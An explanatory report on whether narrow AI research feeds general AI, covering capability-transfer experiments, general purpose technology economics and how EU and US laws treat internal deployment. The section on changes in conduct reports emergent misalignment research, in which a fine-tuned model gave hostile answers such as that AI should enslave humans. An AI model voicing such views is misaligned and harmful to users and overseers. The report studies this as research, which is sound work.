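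Even if the 72% figure is roughly right, it rests on a single invention, the transformer, so it doesn't establish that translation research produced 72% of the progress in general AI. If a language-modelling project had produced the same design, the contribution of narrow work would have dropped from most of the total to very little, with no change in how AI research works. Much of the gain also depended on later spending. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and it grew to its later size because companies building general models spent far more on training. The experiments also can't show how long it would have taken the field to find a similar design if Google's translation researchers hadn't.

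### The projects that led nowhere

Both studies begin with methods that succeeded, so they are subject to survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. Barnett acknowledges one form of this bias: he could count the compute behind published experiments but not behind earlier failures. For a law on narrow AI, the more serious gap is that both studies omit the narrow projects that never produced a general method.

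Suppose researchers run 8,000 narrow projects and 200 projects aimed at general methods, and ten lasting methods result, four of them from the narrow projects. Then 40% of lasting methods have narrow origins, but the chance that a given narrow project produces one is 1 in 2,000, compared with 3 in 100 for a general project. The 40% is useful for explaining the history of AI, but a regulator deciding which projects to inspect needs to know the chance for each kind of project, which neither study reports.

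A very rough calculation suggests that the chance of a paper producing a general method is low. In *Deep learning, deep change?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) searched about 134,000 papers, mostly in computer science, for work on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Its share rose from 3% of papers before 2012 to 15% afterwards, which implies well over ten thousand papers. Barnett's catalogue has three deep learning methods from before 2018: byte-pair encoding, the transformer and AdamW. He studied only two families of models and must have missed many methods. But even if he missed 99 of every 100 that became general, the total would be 300, so only about 3% of the papers would have produced one.

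Someone could get better evidence by taking every paper, famous or not, from a few translation, speech and vision conferences between 2012 and 2018 and listing the new methods in each. They could then check which methods appear in the technical reports of general-purpose models over the following ten years, and do the same for papers that aimed at general methods from the start. This would give the missing rates for published work. Unpublished failures would be harder to recover, though interviewing the researchers might help.

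To test foresight, experts could read the papers in the same sample with the names removed and guess which methods would spread. Many would recognise the transformer, so a cleaner test would be to have them guess about this year's narrow papers and check the guesses later.

### What economists say about foresight

In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, an essay from the mid-1990s, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg described how well-informed people had badly misjudged new technologies. Lawyers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, were at first unwilling to patent the laser because they saw no use for it in telephones. Lasers later became essential to telephone networks, but only once engineers had good optical fibre to send the light through. Rosenberg argued that an invention's value often depends on other inventions that don't exist yet.

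The transformer fits this account well. Its later value depended on much larger GPU clusters, huge collections of web text, and companies willing to pay for both. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues reported that it beat every earlier single model at translating into French, with less than a quarter of the training compute of the previous best one. Readers could not have predicted from the translation scores what the design would do with a hundred thousand times the compute. However, Rosenberg's cases are also a selection, because people remember the lawyers who dismissed the laser and forget those who dismissed inventions that really were useless.

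In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg published a theory of "general purpose technologies", such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the microchip. In their account, such a technology can serve many industries, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Progress in the technology and progress in those industries make each other more valuable. Better chips, for example, make it worthwhile to write better software, which increases the demand for chips. But neither the technology's makers nor its adopters collect the full benefit of their own work, so both tend to invest too little and too late.

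Klinger and colleagues describe how cheap microchips made video games possible and how the games industry then created demand for GPUs, which people in other fields now use to process data in parallel. Gaming, a narrow use of computers, thus helped pay for the hardware behind general AI.

On this theory, heavy duties on narrow AI products could slow general AI even if no rule mentioned methods, because they would shrink the market that rewards better methods. Even for someone who wants general AI to slow down, this would be a wasteful way to do it, since much of the harm would fall on patients and other users of narrow products, while companies building general models could continue their own experiments.

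Klinger and colleagues also tested whether deep learning is a general purpose technology by looking for rapid growth, spread into new subjects, and influence in those subjects. It passed all three tests. The number of papers grew rapidly, deep learning gained ground in almost every branch of computer science they examined, and in most branches it had more than its share of highly cited papers. But it passed only once it was already spreading. Research on neural networks goes back to the 1950s, and the same tests would have missed it for about sixty years.

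Economists also have a related idea, the "invention of a method of inventing". Zvi Griliches introduced the phrase in 1957 to describe hybrid corn, which was both a crop and a way of breeding varieties suited to each region. In *Deep Learning in Science*, Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020) apply the idea to deep learning and find that its use spread exponentially through all the sciences. They note that it is well suited to carrying methods from tidy problems, such as games and image analysis, to messy scientific ones. In the health sciences, papers that used deep learning received more citations on average, but their citation counts also varied more.

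By about 2015 an observer could reasonably have predicted that some deep learning methods would prove useful almost everywhere, but predicting which ones was much harder. A law that required developers to assess a particular translation system for its contribution to general AI would depend on that harder prediction.

### What the inventors said at the time

A method's inventors are usually best placed to predict its future, and several expected wider use. The transformer's inventors tested it on parsing and planned to apply it to images, audio and video, which shows they expected the method to work beyond its original task. Their stated plans did not include a single model that could do many tasks, the capability that made the transformer matter to regulators.

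The inventors of preference learning looked further ahead, but they set out to build a general method, so their success at predicting one is weak evidence of what researchers doing narrow work can foresee.

Sennrich and colleagues are a better test, because byte-pair encoding is the clearest narrow case in the table. They suggested two directions for future work, both in translation: choosing the best vocabulary size for a given pair of languages, and splitting words in ways that make the two languages easier to match. They expected the method to suit most language pairs, and none of their plans involved chatbots. If a regulator had asked them in 2015 whether their work would advance general AI, they might well have honestly said no.

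Loshchilov and Hutter wrote that AdamW still needed testing on a wider range of tasks. Kudo and Richardson hoped that SentencePiece would help researchers build systems that work across languages. *GPipe* (2018) advertises that its technique works for any network built as a sequence of layers.

So a regulator who asked inventors about wider uses would have heard of some in most of these cases. But researchers routinely suggest wider uses for their methods, which is easy to do and may help to get a paper published. They surely had the same hopes for many methods that were later forgotten. Without a sample that includes those methods, nobody can say how much an inventor's optimism should raise our estimate of the chance that a method will prove useful elsewhere.

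Early experiments can also mislead. In small-scale tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was only 7.9-fold. They warn that researchers may not recognise the value of such a method until they have used a lot of compute on it, and that some methods might even do worse at small scale and better at large scale. An assessor with a modest budget would tend to reject those methods.

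A general method is much easier to recognise once people start to adopt it. OpenAI's first GPT model appeared in June 2018, a year after the transformer paper and seven months after the AdamW paper, and it used both methods. Around that time, other researchers also tried AdamW on face detection and on recordings of brain activity. The GPT model also used byte-pair encoding, which had taken about three years to reach it. Someone tracking the methods used in large language models could have picked out all three by the end of 2018, four years before most people had heard of a chatbot built on them, without guessing in 2015 or 2017 which narrow papers would matter.

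## Does training a model on one task make it better at others?

Since 2025, many researchers have tested capability transfer directly, by training a model on one task and checking whether its scores on other tasks change. Training on puzzles or games often improves a language model's mathematics, but some kinds of narrow training make a model worse at unrelated tasks. Nearly all of these experiments began with models that were already general, which limits what lawmakers can learn from them about narrow AI.

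Most of them use reinforcement learning with checkable answers, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. A simple program marks the model's attempts at a problem, and training reinforces the reasoning behind the correct ones. Nobody has to show the model how to reason, so training can strengthen any habit that tends to produce right answers. Transfer is plausible because a habit such as checking each step is useful in both puzzles and algebra.

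### From logic puzzles to olympiad problems

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, further trained OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on four kinds of logic puzzle. In one, Bridges, the player connects islands so that each has the number of bridges written on it. They included no mathematics problems in this training, then tested the model on 100 very hard olympiad problems.

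Their main measure is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of 32 tries. If the model has a chance p of solving a problem in one try, then

chance of at least one success in 32 tries = 1 − (1 − p)³²

A problem that the model solves one time in 20 therefore has about an 81% chance of counting as solved. The measure is a much better guide to whether the model can solve a problem at all than to how often a user would get a right answer.

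The model first learned to imitate correct puzzle solutions written by DeepSeek Reasoner, a stronger model. The researchers then ran two versions of reinforcement learning, each starting from the resulting model. One version rewarded only correct or partly correct puzzle grids. The other added a bonus for correct solutions whose reasoning was unusual.

| Model | Olympiad problems, one try | Olympiad problems, 32 tries | AIME 2025, one try |
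|---|---|---|---|
| Before puzzle training | 1.5% | 16% | 9.4% |
| After imitation | 2.7% | 23% | 27.0% |
| After imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% | 29.6% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2% | 36% | 28.5% |

The rise from 16% to 36% is large, but the final model would still almost always get one of these problems wrong on a single try. On the easier AIME, a school competition, the single-try score tripled, and nearly all of that gain came from imitation.

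To find out what had changed, the researchers built a classifier that sorts a model's written reasoning into nine kinds of step, such as computing, checking, guessing and backtracking. On the olympiad problems, the original model averaged 2.8 steps per attempt and almost never guessed or backtracked. After imitating puzzle solutions, it averaged 19.6 steps, including four checks. Ordinary reinforcement learning then doubled the typical length of an unbroken run of setting up, computing and checking, but it cut guessing by 70% and backtracking by 80%. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once the model's first approach to a puzzle usually works, it gains nothing by trying alternatives. On hard mathematics the first approach often fails, so the bonus helped by keeping alternatives in use.

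Little evidence supports the last part of this explanation. The version with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary version did not. It made 24 successful attempts at those problems, and only 3 of those attempts showed signs of guessing and backtracking.

The model also learned from sources other than the puzzles. DeepSeek's reasoning models had trained on mathematics, so the puzzle solutions may have passed on habits learned from mathematics. OLMo 3 had also already learned a lot of mathematics, which is partly why the researchers chose it, and they describe the gains as better searching and checking with existing knowledge. They tested only one base model, and the six-point gain from ordinary reinforcement learning on a 100-problem test is only six more correct answers.

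### From games to geometry

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used two games to train a 7-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. In one, the model played Snake against another snake, and in the other it judged whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. Its average score on three tests of mathematics with pictures rose from 47.7% to 50.6%, slightly above the 50.1% of a similar model that other researchers had trained on mathematics. Its geometry score rose from 44.8% to 57.1%, while its general vision scores hardly changed.

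As a control, the researchers also trained the model on Snake with random moves marked as correct. Its average score across mathematics, geometry and questions about 3D scenes was then 49.4%, compared with 49.1% before training. Training with the correct moves raised the average to 62.3%, so the gain depended on learning to play well rather than on extra training alone. A model that copied good Snake moves, without reinforcement learning, fell to 38.0% in mathematics, a worse result than imitation produced in the puzzle study.

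However, the game instructions contained mathematical hints, such as advice to find the nearest apple by calculating distances on the grid. Without the hints, Snake training raised the mathematics score only from 47.7% to 48.0%, though the geometry score still rose by more than five points. The hints seem to explain most of the gain in mathematics and about half of the gain in geometry.

Researchers can also train deliberately for transfer. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) had a model play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against itself. GPT-4 evaluated the model's reasoning and gave more credit for general ideas, such as listing the cases and calculating an expected value, than for rules of thumb about cards. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, rose from 10% to 20%, or from three problems to six. Its score on the AMC, another math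 competition, rose from 50% to 60%, while an earlier method that rewarded only winning lowered it to 45%. Developers can apparently make transfer more likely by rewarding general reasoning, but may get little of it if they train a model only to play poker well.

A later and broader test also found transfer from games. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 games drawn as grids of text symbols, then tested it on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks. Accuracy rose from 56.0% to 63.5%, compared with 62.3% after training on mathematics and 59.0% after training on code. Reasoning Gym includes some games, so part of the test resembled the training. The comparison may also favor games, because a game can produce new levels indefinitely, while the mathematics and code models trained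 on fixed sets of 100 problems. Results on separate tests of competition mathematics and software engineering were inconclusive.

### When narrow training helps and when it hurts

How much training on one task helps with others depends heavily on which tasks researchers choose. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a program will do). They trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one field at a time and tested them on all six.

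Models often improved at mathematics, code and science even when they were trained in another field, but they improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly when trained on those directly. Cheng and colleagues think this is because pretraining had included so much mathematics, code and science that almost any practice in reasoning could bring out abilities the models already had. Pretraining had included far fewer logic puzzles, so the models still had to learn that skill. This would explain why training on puzzles and games seems to help with mathematics in particular.

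Even within the favoured fields, transfer was weaker on hard problems than on easy ones. A model trained mainly on difficult mathematics problems scored 5.9 points higher on the AIME than one trained on mixed mathematics, but 9.2 points lower on a basic programming test.

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study on mathematics, code and puzzles with a 7-billion-parameter model. Each row of the table gives the average scores after one kind of training.

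| Training | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 67.5% | 9.1% |
| Mathematics | 47.5% | 64.2% | 22.4% |
| Puzzles | 29.5% | 71.4% | 62.0% |
| Code | 19.2% | 74.0% | 22.6% |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7% | 44.9% | 49.8% |

Puzzle training improved every score, but code training slightly reduced the mathematics score. Combining mathematics and puzzles cut the code score by more than 20 points, although neither caused a comparable drop on its own. The largest drop came from training only on CountDown, an exercise in combining given numbers to reach a target. The model's CountDown score rose from 1% to 77%, while its code score fell from 67.5% to 29.6%. When Li and colleagues started from a version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions, the same training lowered its code score by only about two points.

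That difference suggests that some of the apparent loss comes from format. A model that can solve a problem may still fail a test because it writes the answer in the wrong form. Li and colleagues gave one puzzle-trained model the same programming test with different standard wording around the questions, and its score ranged from 3% to 64%. Format may also explain why the two studies conflict on zebra puzzles (logic puzzles about who lives in which house). In Li's experiments, mathematics training raised the score on these puzzles from 0.3% to 21.5%. In Cheng's tests, two models of the same size and family that had trained on mathematics scored 1% or less.

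Some gains also look like format effects. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on algorithmic tasks, and its score rose from 23.8% to 52.9% in algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% in geometry. The 0.8% score might mean that the model rarely answered in the required form, and the researchers say that early progress in training came partly from learning the format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) avoids this problem by using a test on which the base model already formatted its answers correctly. Reinforcement learning on finding counterexamples to mathematical statements raised the model's score on school word problems from 83% to 88%, while imitation alone didn't help. Both tasks are mathematical, though, so the result doesn't show transfer to other fields.

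*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the least encouraging results. It compares 18 published models with the models they were trained from. On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.9 points in the fields it covered and lowered it by 3.2 points elsewhere. Results outside the training field ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24.

These models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code, and one on subjects such as law and medicine. None improved significantly on the other fields taken together. But mathematics training helped with code, and training on law and medicine helped with mathematics, even though it made the model worse at questions like those it was trained on. When the researchers repeated the mathematics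 training on a different base model, that model gained 1.4 points outside mathematics. Overall transfer can therefore depend on the base model.

Studies from 2026 mostly confirm that transfer is common but uneven. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* calculated each trained model's guaranteed minimum accuracy in other fields and found improvements in nine of twelve pairings. Training on mathematics was the most useful, while training on database queries did the most harm to mathematics. *Transferability for General Reasoning* also found that some training fields benefited other fields far more than others did. In *Where and What to Reward?*, training on ordinary chat requests, with rewards from a model of human preferences, improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. A company could therefore improve a chatbot's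 mathematics without intending to.

All of these experiments used fairly small models. Cheng and colleagues saw much the same pattern in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues found no sign that larger models transferred better. But the same percentages may not apply to today's most capable models.

### Changes in conduct

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves outside the task it was trained on. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. They named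 the effect "emergent misalignment".

An explanation has to account for one of the experiment's controls, recounted in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so it depended on the apparent intention behind the code rather than the code itself.

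One theory is that a general model has learned from its training text to imitate many characters, including malicious ones, and that training on flawed code strengthens a malicious one. The persona study looked for a pattern of internal activity corresponding to such a character. When the researchers blocked this pattern throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model that had never been fine-tuned, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. Because they could both prevent and produce the effect, this is strong evidence that the pattern matters, at least in the models they tested. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before narrow training helps predict how badly it will answer particular questions afterwards.

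Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes two other explanations, one based on the intentions or context that the data implies and another on the training process. It also cites evidence that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the basic finding, which researchers have reproduced in several families of models.

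A developer who tested only the code a coding assistant writes would probably miss this effect. The developer could also cause it unintentionally, since a carelessly collected set of programs could contain many undisclosed flaws. It is unclear how many flaws an ordinary data set would need before the model's answers changed noticeably.

### Systems that were narrow from the start

The AlphaZero network that learned chess from scratch cannot take a question about geometry as input. Similarly, DeepMind used the same method for 49 Atari games in 2015 but trained a separate network on each, so skill learned in one game did not carry over to the others.

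The model that Xie and colleagues trained on Snake and rotation could try Atari games it had never practised because it could already read instructions and interpret pictures. Its total score across seven games rose from 1,253 to 2,251. However, 700 points of that gain came from *Ms. Pac-Man*, and its score on *Breakout* fell. The comparison with DeepMind's networks suggests that narrow training has wide effects when it acts on abilities a model already has. None of these experiments shows that a network trained from scratch on one game, or on pairs of English and German sentences, would become better at programming.

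A large model trained from scratch on DNA sequences may be an intermediate case. Its subject is narrow, but its data is varied enough that it could learn several useful biological skills. Evidence from a chess network would not be enough to determine what such a model can do.

Training from scratch may not always be a practical way to keep AI narrow, either. In experiments on an artificial task, *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) found that some narrow skills depend on simpler ones, and that a network sometimes needs a broad range of examples to learn them, with the easier examples acting as a kind of curriculum. The study also looked at starting with a general model and removing the parts that a narrow task doesn't need, which is difficult because a skill is often spread across parts of the network that also serve other skills. The researchers tried extra training to gather the wanted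 skill into separable parts and make the model unlearn the rest. A company that only fine-tunes a general model hasn't taken these steps.

### Narrow products built on general models

An insurer might fine-tune a general model on claims and sell the result as a claims assistant. The law may classify the product by its use, but the assistant probably still has many abilities unrelated to insurance. The base model is likely to be a better guide to those abilities than the fine-tuning. In the study by Xie and colleagues, for example, the model scored 47.7% in mathematics before it was trained on games, and the training added 2.9 points.

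How much this matters depends on what people can do with the product. Customers can't easily use the assistant to write malicious software if it accepts only a standard form and returns one of five categories, but they might if it has an open text box. If the insurer publishes the model's parameters, anyone with modest computing power can retrain it for something else. The full puzzle training with the bonus, for example, took about 632 GPU-hours, or a little over three days on eight GPUs.

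A description of the claims assistant's intended purpose therefore leaves out facts a regulator would need, though such a description may be adequate for a chess program trained only on chess. The insurer could supply some of those facts by running the same broad set of tests before and after fine-tuning, including questions about conduct unrelated to claims. The base model's developer is better placed to write the tests because it knows more about what the original model could do. The insurer would still have to run them on its own version, because the experiments don't provide a reliable way to predict which abilities a particular round of training will improve or damage.

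## Do existing or proposed laws reach a method before it is in a product?

Current AI laws barely apply to a method before somebody builds it into a large model or a product. The EU's AI Act exempts most research until somebody sells or uses the result, and the frontier AI laws in California and New York apply only to developers of very large models. Several proposals would impose earlier duties on the companies that train those models, but not on a small university team that discovered a general method while working on a narrow task.

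### The EU's research exemptions

The AI Act exempts research in two ways. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls these the scientific-use exemption and the development-phase exemption.

The scientific-use exemption in Article 2(6) covers models and systems developed and put into service only for scientific research. A university can build a program to analyse cancer images in its laboratory and have no duties under the Act, as long as nobody uses it to diagnose patients. But if the university buys a company's diagnostic tool and uses it only for research, the tool isn't exempt, because the company developed it for another purpose.

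The development-phase exemption in Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, even if the developer has planned to sell the result from the start. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a hospital that tries out an unfinished diagnostic program needs approval from the authorities and its patients' consent. It can be hard to tell what counts as real-world testing. For example, a program might record conversations in a hospital room and send them to the developer's laboratory without showing the doctors anything. Meszaros and colleagues think this may still be real-world testing if the program is meant for diagnosis.

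The definition of a general-purpose model has a matching exclusion, so a company's experimental language models are outside those rules too.

These provisions all concern models and systems. The Act sets no duties for methods, so a method needs no exemption. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a model built purely for research loses its exemption if somebody later finds a commercial use for it, which researchers often can't predict. The Act is unclear on this, but the question rarely matters for a method, because a company can use the same technique to train its own model instead of using the research model.

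### From a paper to a product

Suppose three researchers at a Belgian university want to improve speech recognition for Flemish dialects. They find a training algorithm that reaches the same accuracy with a quarter of the compute. They test it on a small speech model trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP and publish the paper and the code.

Engineers at a large American AI company read the paper and try the algorithm on small language models. It works, so the company uses it to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company's staff use the model for four months to write code and plan experiments. The company then releases it in Europe and the United States.

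| Stage | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| University publishes the algorithm | No duties | No duties |
| Company tries it on small models | No duties | No duties tied to these models |
| Company trains the large model | Notify the Commission and start assessing risks | Safety framework applies |
| Staff use the model internally | Disputed | Risk review before "extensive" use, then quarterly summaries |
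| Company releases the model | Full duties for general-purpose models | Public transparency report |

The first duties apply when a company trains a large model. In the EU, the company must notify the Commission when the model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Pistillo (2026) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development. So the development-phase exemption is narrower than its wording suggests.

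These early duties concern the model's size and risks. The algorithm may come to a regulator's attention only at release. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, signatories must submit a detailed Model Report, including a broad description of the techniques they plan to use to develop the model over the next six months. This is the closest the European rules come to requiring information about methods, and by release the company has already used the algorithm.

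### Does use inside the company count?

The four months of internal use are the most contested stage. Four months is a realistic length, since OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo cites an early 2026 estimate that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

He argues that the AI Act probably covers such use. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", and the definition doesn't require an outside customer. The wording for general-purpose models mentions only placing them on the market, but under one of the Act's recitals, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. To help with research, a model needs access to code, tools and computers, and connecting it to them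 makes it part of a system.

Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would have an odd result. The Act would apply to a company's internal use of a narrow system, such as a protein-structure predictor, but not to its internal use of a much more capable general model. (The narrow system would often have few duties anyway.)

A company could cite the same recital, which lifts the model duties when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. That defence would be weak if the model is helping to build the company's next commercial model, but better if it only tidies up internal records. The company would have a stronger argument if it used the model only in San Francisco, because that isn't obviously use "in the Union". Pistillo thinks the Act could still apply if the company's European staff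 use the results, but he accepts that the whole question remains open.

The company might also claim that its internal model is exempt because it does scientific research. A recital contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither. To interpret the terms, Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research develops a product or improves its production, for instance by scaling up a process in a pilot plant.

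Pistillo draws two tests from this, the scale of the research and its purpose. By these tests, training a small model to deceive in order to study deception is scientific research, and so is examining a model's internals to learn how it computes. Making better use of GPUs or fixing weaknesses in an existing AI product is product-oriented.

Neither scale nor purpose works well as a test for a general method. The Flemish speech algorithm began at laboratory scale, as most methods do, and still ended up in a huge commercial model. Scale can also mislead in the other direction, because some pure science is enormous. About 3,000 physicists signed the paper announcing the Higgs boson from one experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. Purpose is hard to judge at the time of a discovery, because work that looks like science then can look like product development a year later. Pistillo acknowledges,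 for example, that an AI system might invent a new way for models to learn, which the company then adopts for all its later models.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, read the Act similarly, but they rely on an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, so their reading is not independent support. They worry more about problems that could remain even if the Act applies. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it and connect it to new tools every day in February. By March the model could do far more, although no single change seemed important enough to require a new assessment. The company largely decides which changes are important.

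Regulators also have trouble finding out that an internal model exists. Customers, journalists and independent researchers can examine a released model, but not one that only employees can use. A company must submit the detailed Model Report only when it puts a model on the market. Before that, European regulators mostly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents. In the example, the company could discover that the algorithm made training four times as efficient and benefit from it for months before any regulator knew.

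### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both mention internal use, in provisions that Kwon and Casper found nearly identical. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review those assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every quarter, it must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use.

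Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York also requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model there, so officials at least know which companies to watch. California instead legally protects employees who manage safety risks and report concerns.

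Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could have fifty engineers use a model every day and still call it a trial. The quarterly reports contain summaries but not the underlying test results, and neither state can independently check those summaries. A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, and officials can't demand material from a company they don't know about.

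The state laws would become relevant to the speech algorithm once the company trained its frontier model. Even then, a quarterly summary could describe the model's risks accurately without mentioning the algorithm.

Congress could also take away the states' power to set such rules. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 proposal that would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks but bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Rules on internal use would be an obvious target, since they apply before any customer sees a model.

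### Duties that start when a method is scaled up

Lawmakers could leave discovery unregulated and impose duties when somebody uses a method at large scale. The compute thresholds in current laws already work roughly this way. Regulators then don't have to guess which papers will matter. The approach also suits methods like the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale.

But thresholds based on training compute are weakest against methods that save compute. If a rival wanted to match an older model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the Belgian algorithm would let it do so with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of California's threshold. California's frontier law would not cover the new model, even though it would be as capable as the older one. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would still cover it, until two more methods each cut the compute needed by the same factor.

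A law could instead count effective compute:

effective compute = actual compute × efficiency gain

For the rival's model, this gives 5 × 10²⁵ × 4 = 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as for the older model. The gain is hard to measure reliably because it can change with scale, and because the company running the experiments would usually benefit from a low figure.

Kwon and Casper consider triggers that don't depend on training. Duties could start when employees rely on a model for important work, when it gets access to sensitive infrastructure, or when it runs with fewer safeguards than a public version. These triggers are closely tied to risk, but regulators would have to believe what the company told them. Duties could also start when the total compute used to run a model passes a limit, which is easier to check but could cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Under any of these triggers,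 regulators would notice the speech algorithm only after the company had built it into a large or heavily used model.

A law could reach a method before it is in a product by requiring companies to report any method that, for example, halved the compute needed in their own tests. Regulators would then learn of the method while the company was still experimenting with small models. Companies would object, with some reason, because such methods are among their most valuable trade secrets and a leak from the regulator would help their competitors. The requirement would also miss university research unless it applied to everyone, and then many students would have to report ideas that never worked outside their own experiments.

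### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different approach, called entity-based regulation, in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They would base regulation of frontier AI on the company that develops it, using a test such as how much the company spends on AI research and development. California and New York partly do this already through their revenue thresholds.

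A spending test could cover developers that a revenue test misses. A start-up with billions from investors but few customers can train a very large model, and under a revenue test it would escape the heaviest state duties until its sales reached the threshold. A law based on the developer also avoids some arguments about internal use, because it can cover a company's security, experiments and unreleased models together.

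An entity-based law could reach some methods very early. The transformer's inventors worked at Google, so such a law in 2017 could have applied to their employer while the design was still a translation project. It would have made a difference only if it covered ordinary translation research, and few people at the time would have seen a reason for that. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh brought byte-pair encoding to translation, and no plausible spending test for AI companies would have included the university. The Belgian team would be outside the law for the same reason, and the law would reach the algorithm when the American company started to test it.

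### Amodei's outline

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for a law that would act mainly inside AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes stopping or pausing AI development but thinks companies need to slow down. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that on the same day the heads of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for companies to prove their safeguards before each new step.

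Under Amodei's outline, a company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the model. Independent evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees, and check that its safety practices worked as described. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

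The most unusual part is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors, one after another, without people understanding or taking part in the work. He accepts that companies have long used AI for routine research help, such as writing code to filter data, and is looking for a line between that and AI building its own successors. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait.

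Forecasters have estimated how much a waiting period for each new model would delay AI progress. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by a little over one month. The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new model. But each wait delays progress by less than its full length, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

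The two estimates agree partly because they use the same forecasting model, and Lifland says his figures are very uncertain. Still, both fall far short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Even if each wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, the total would be only 84 days. Lifland supports the testing and the embedded evaluators but would prefer a pause in AI research while governments negotiate an international agreement.

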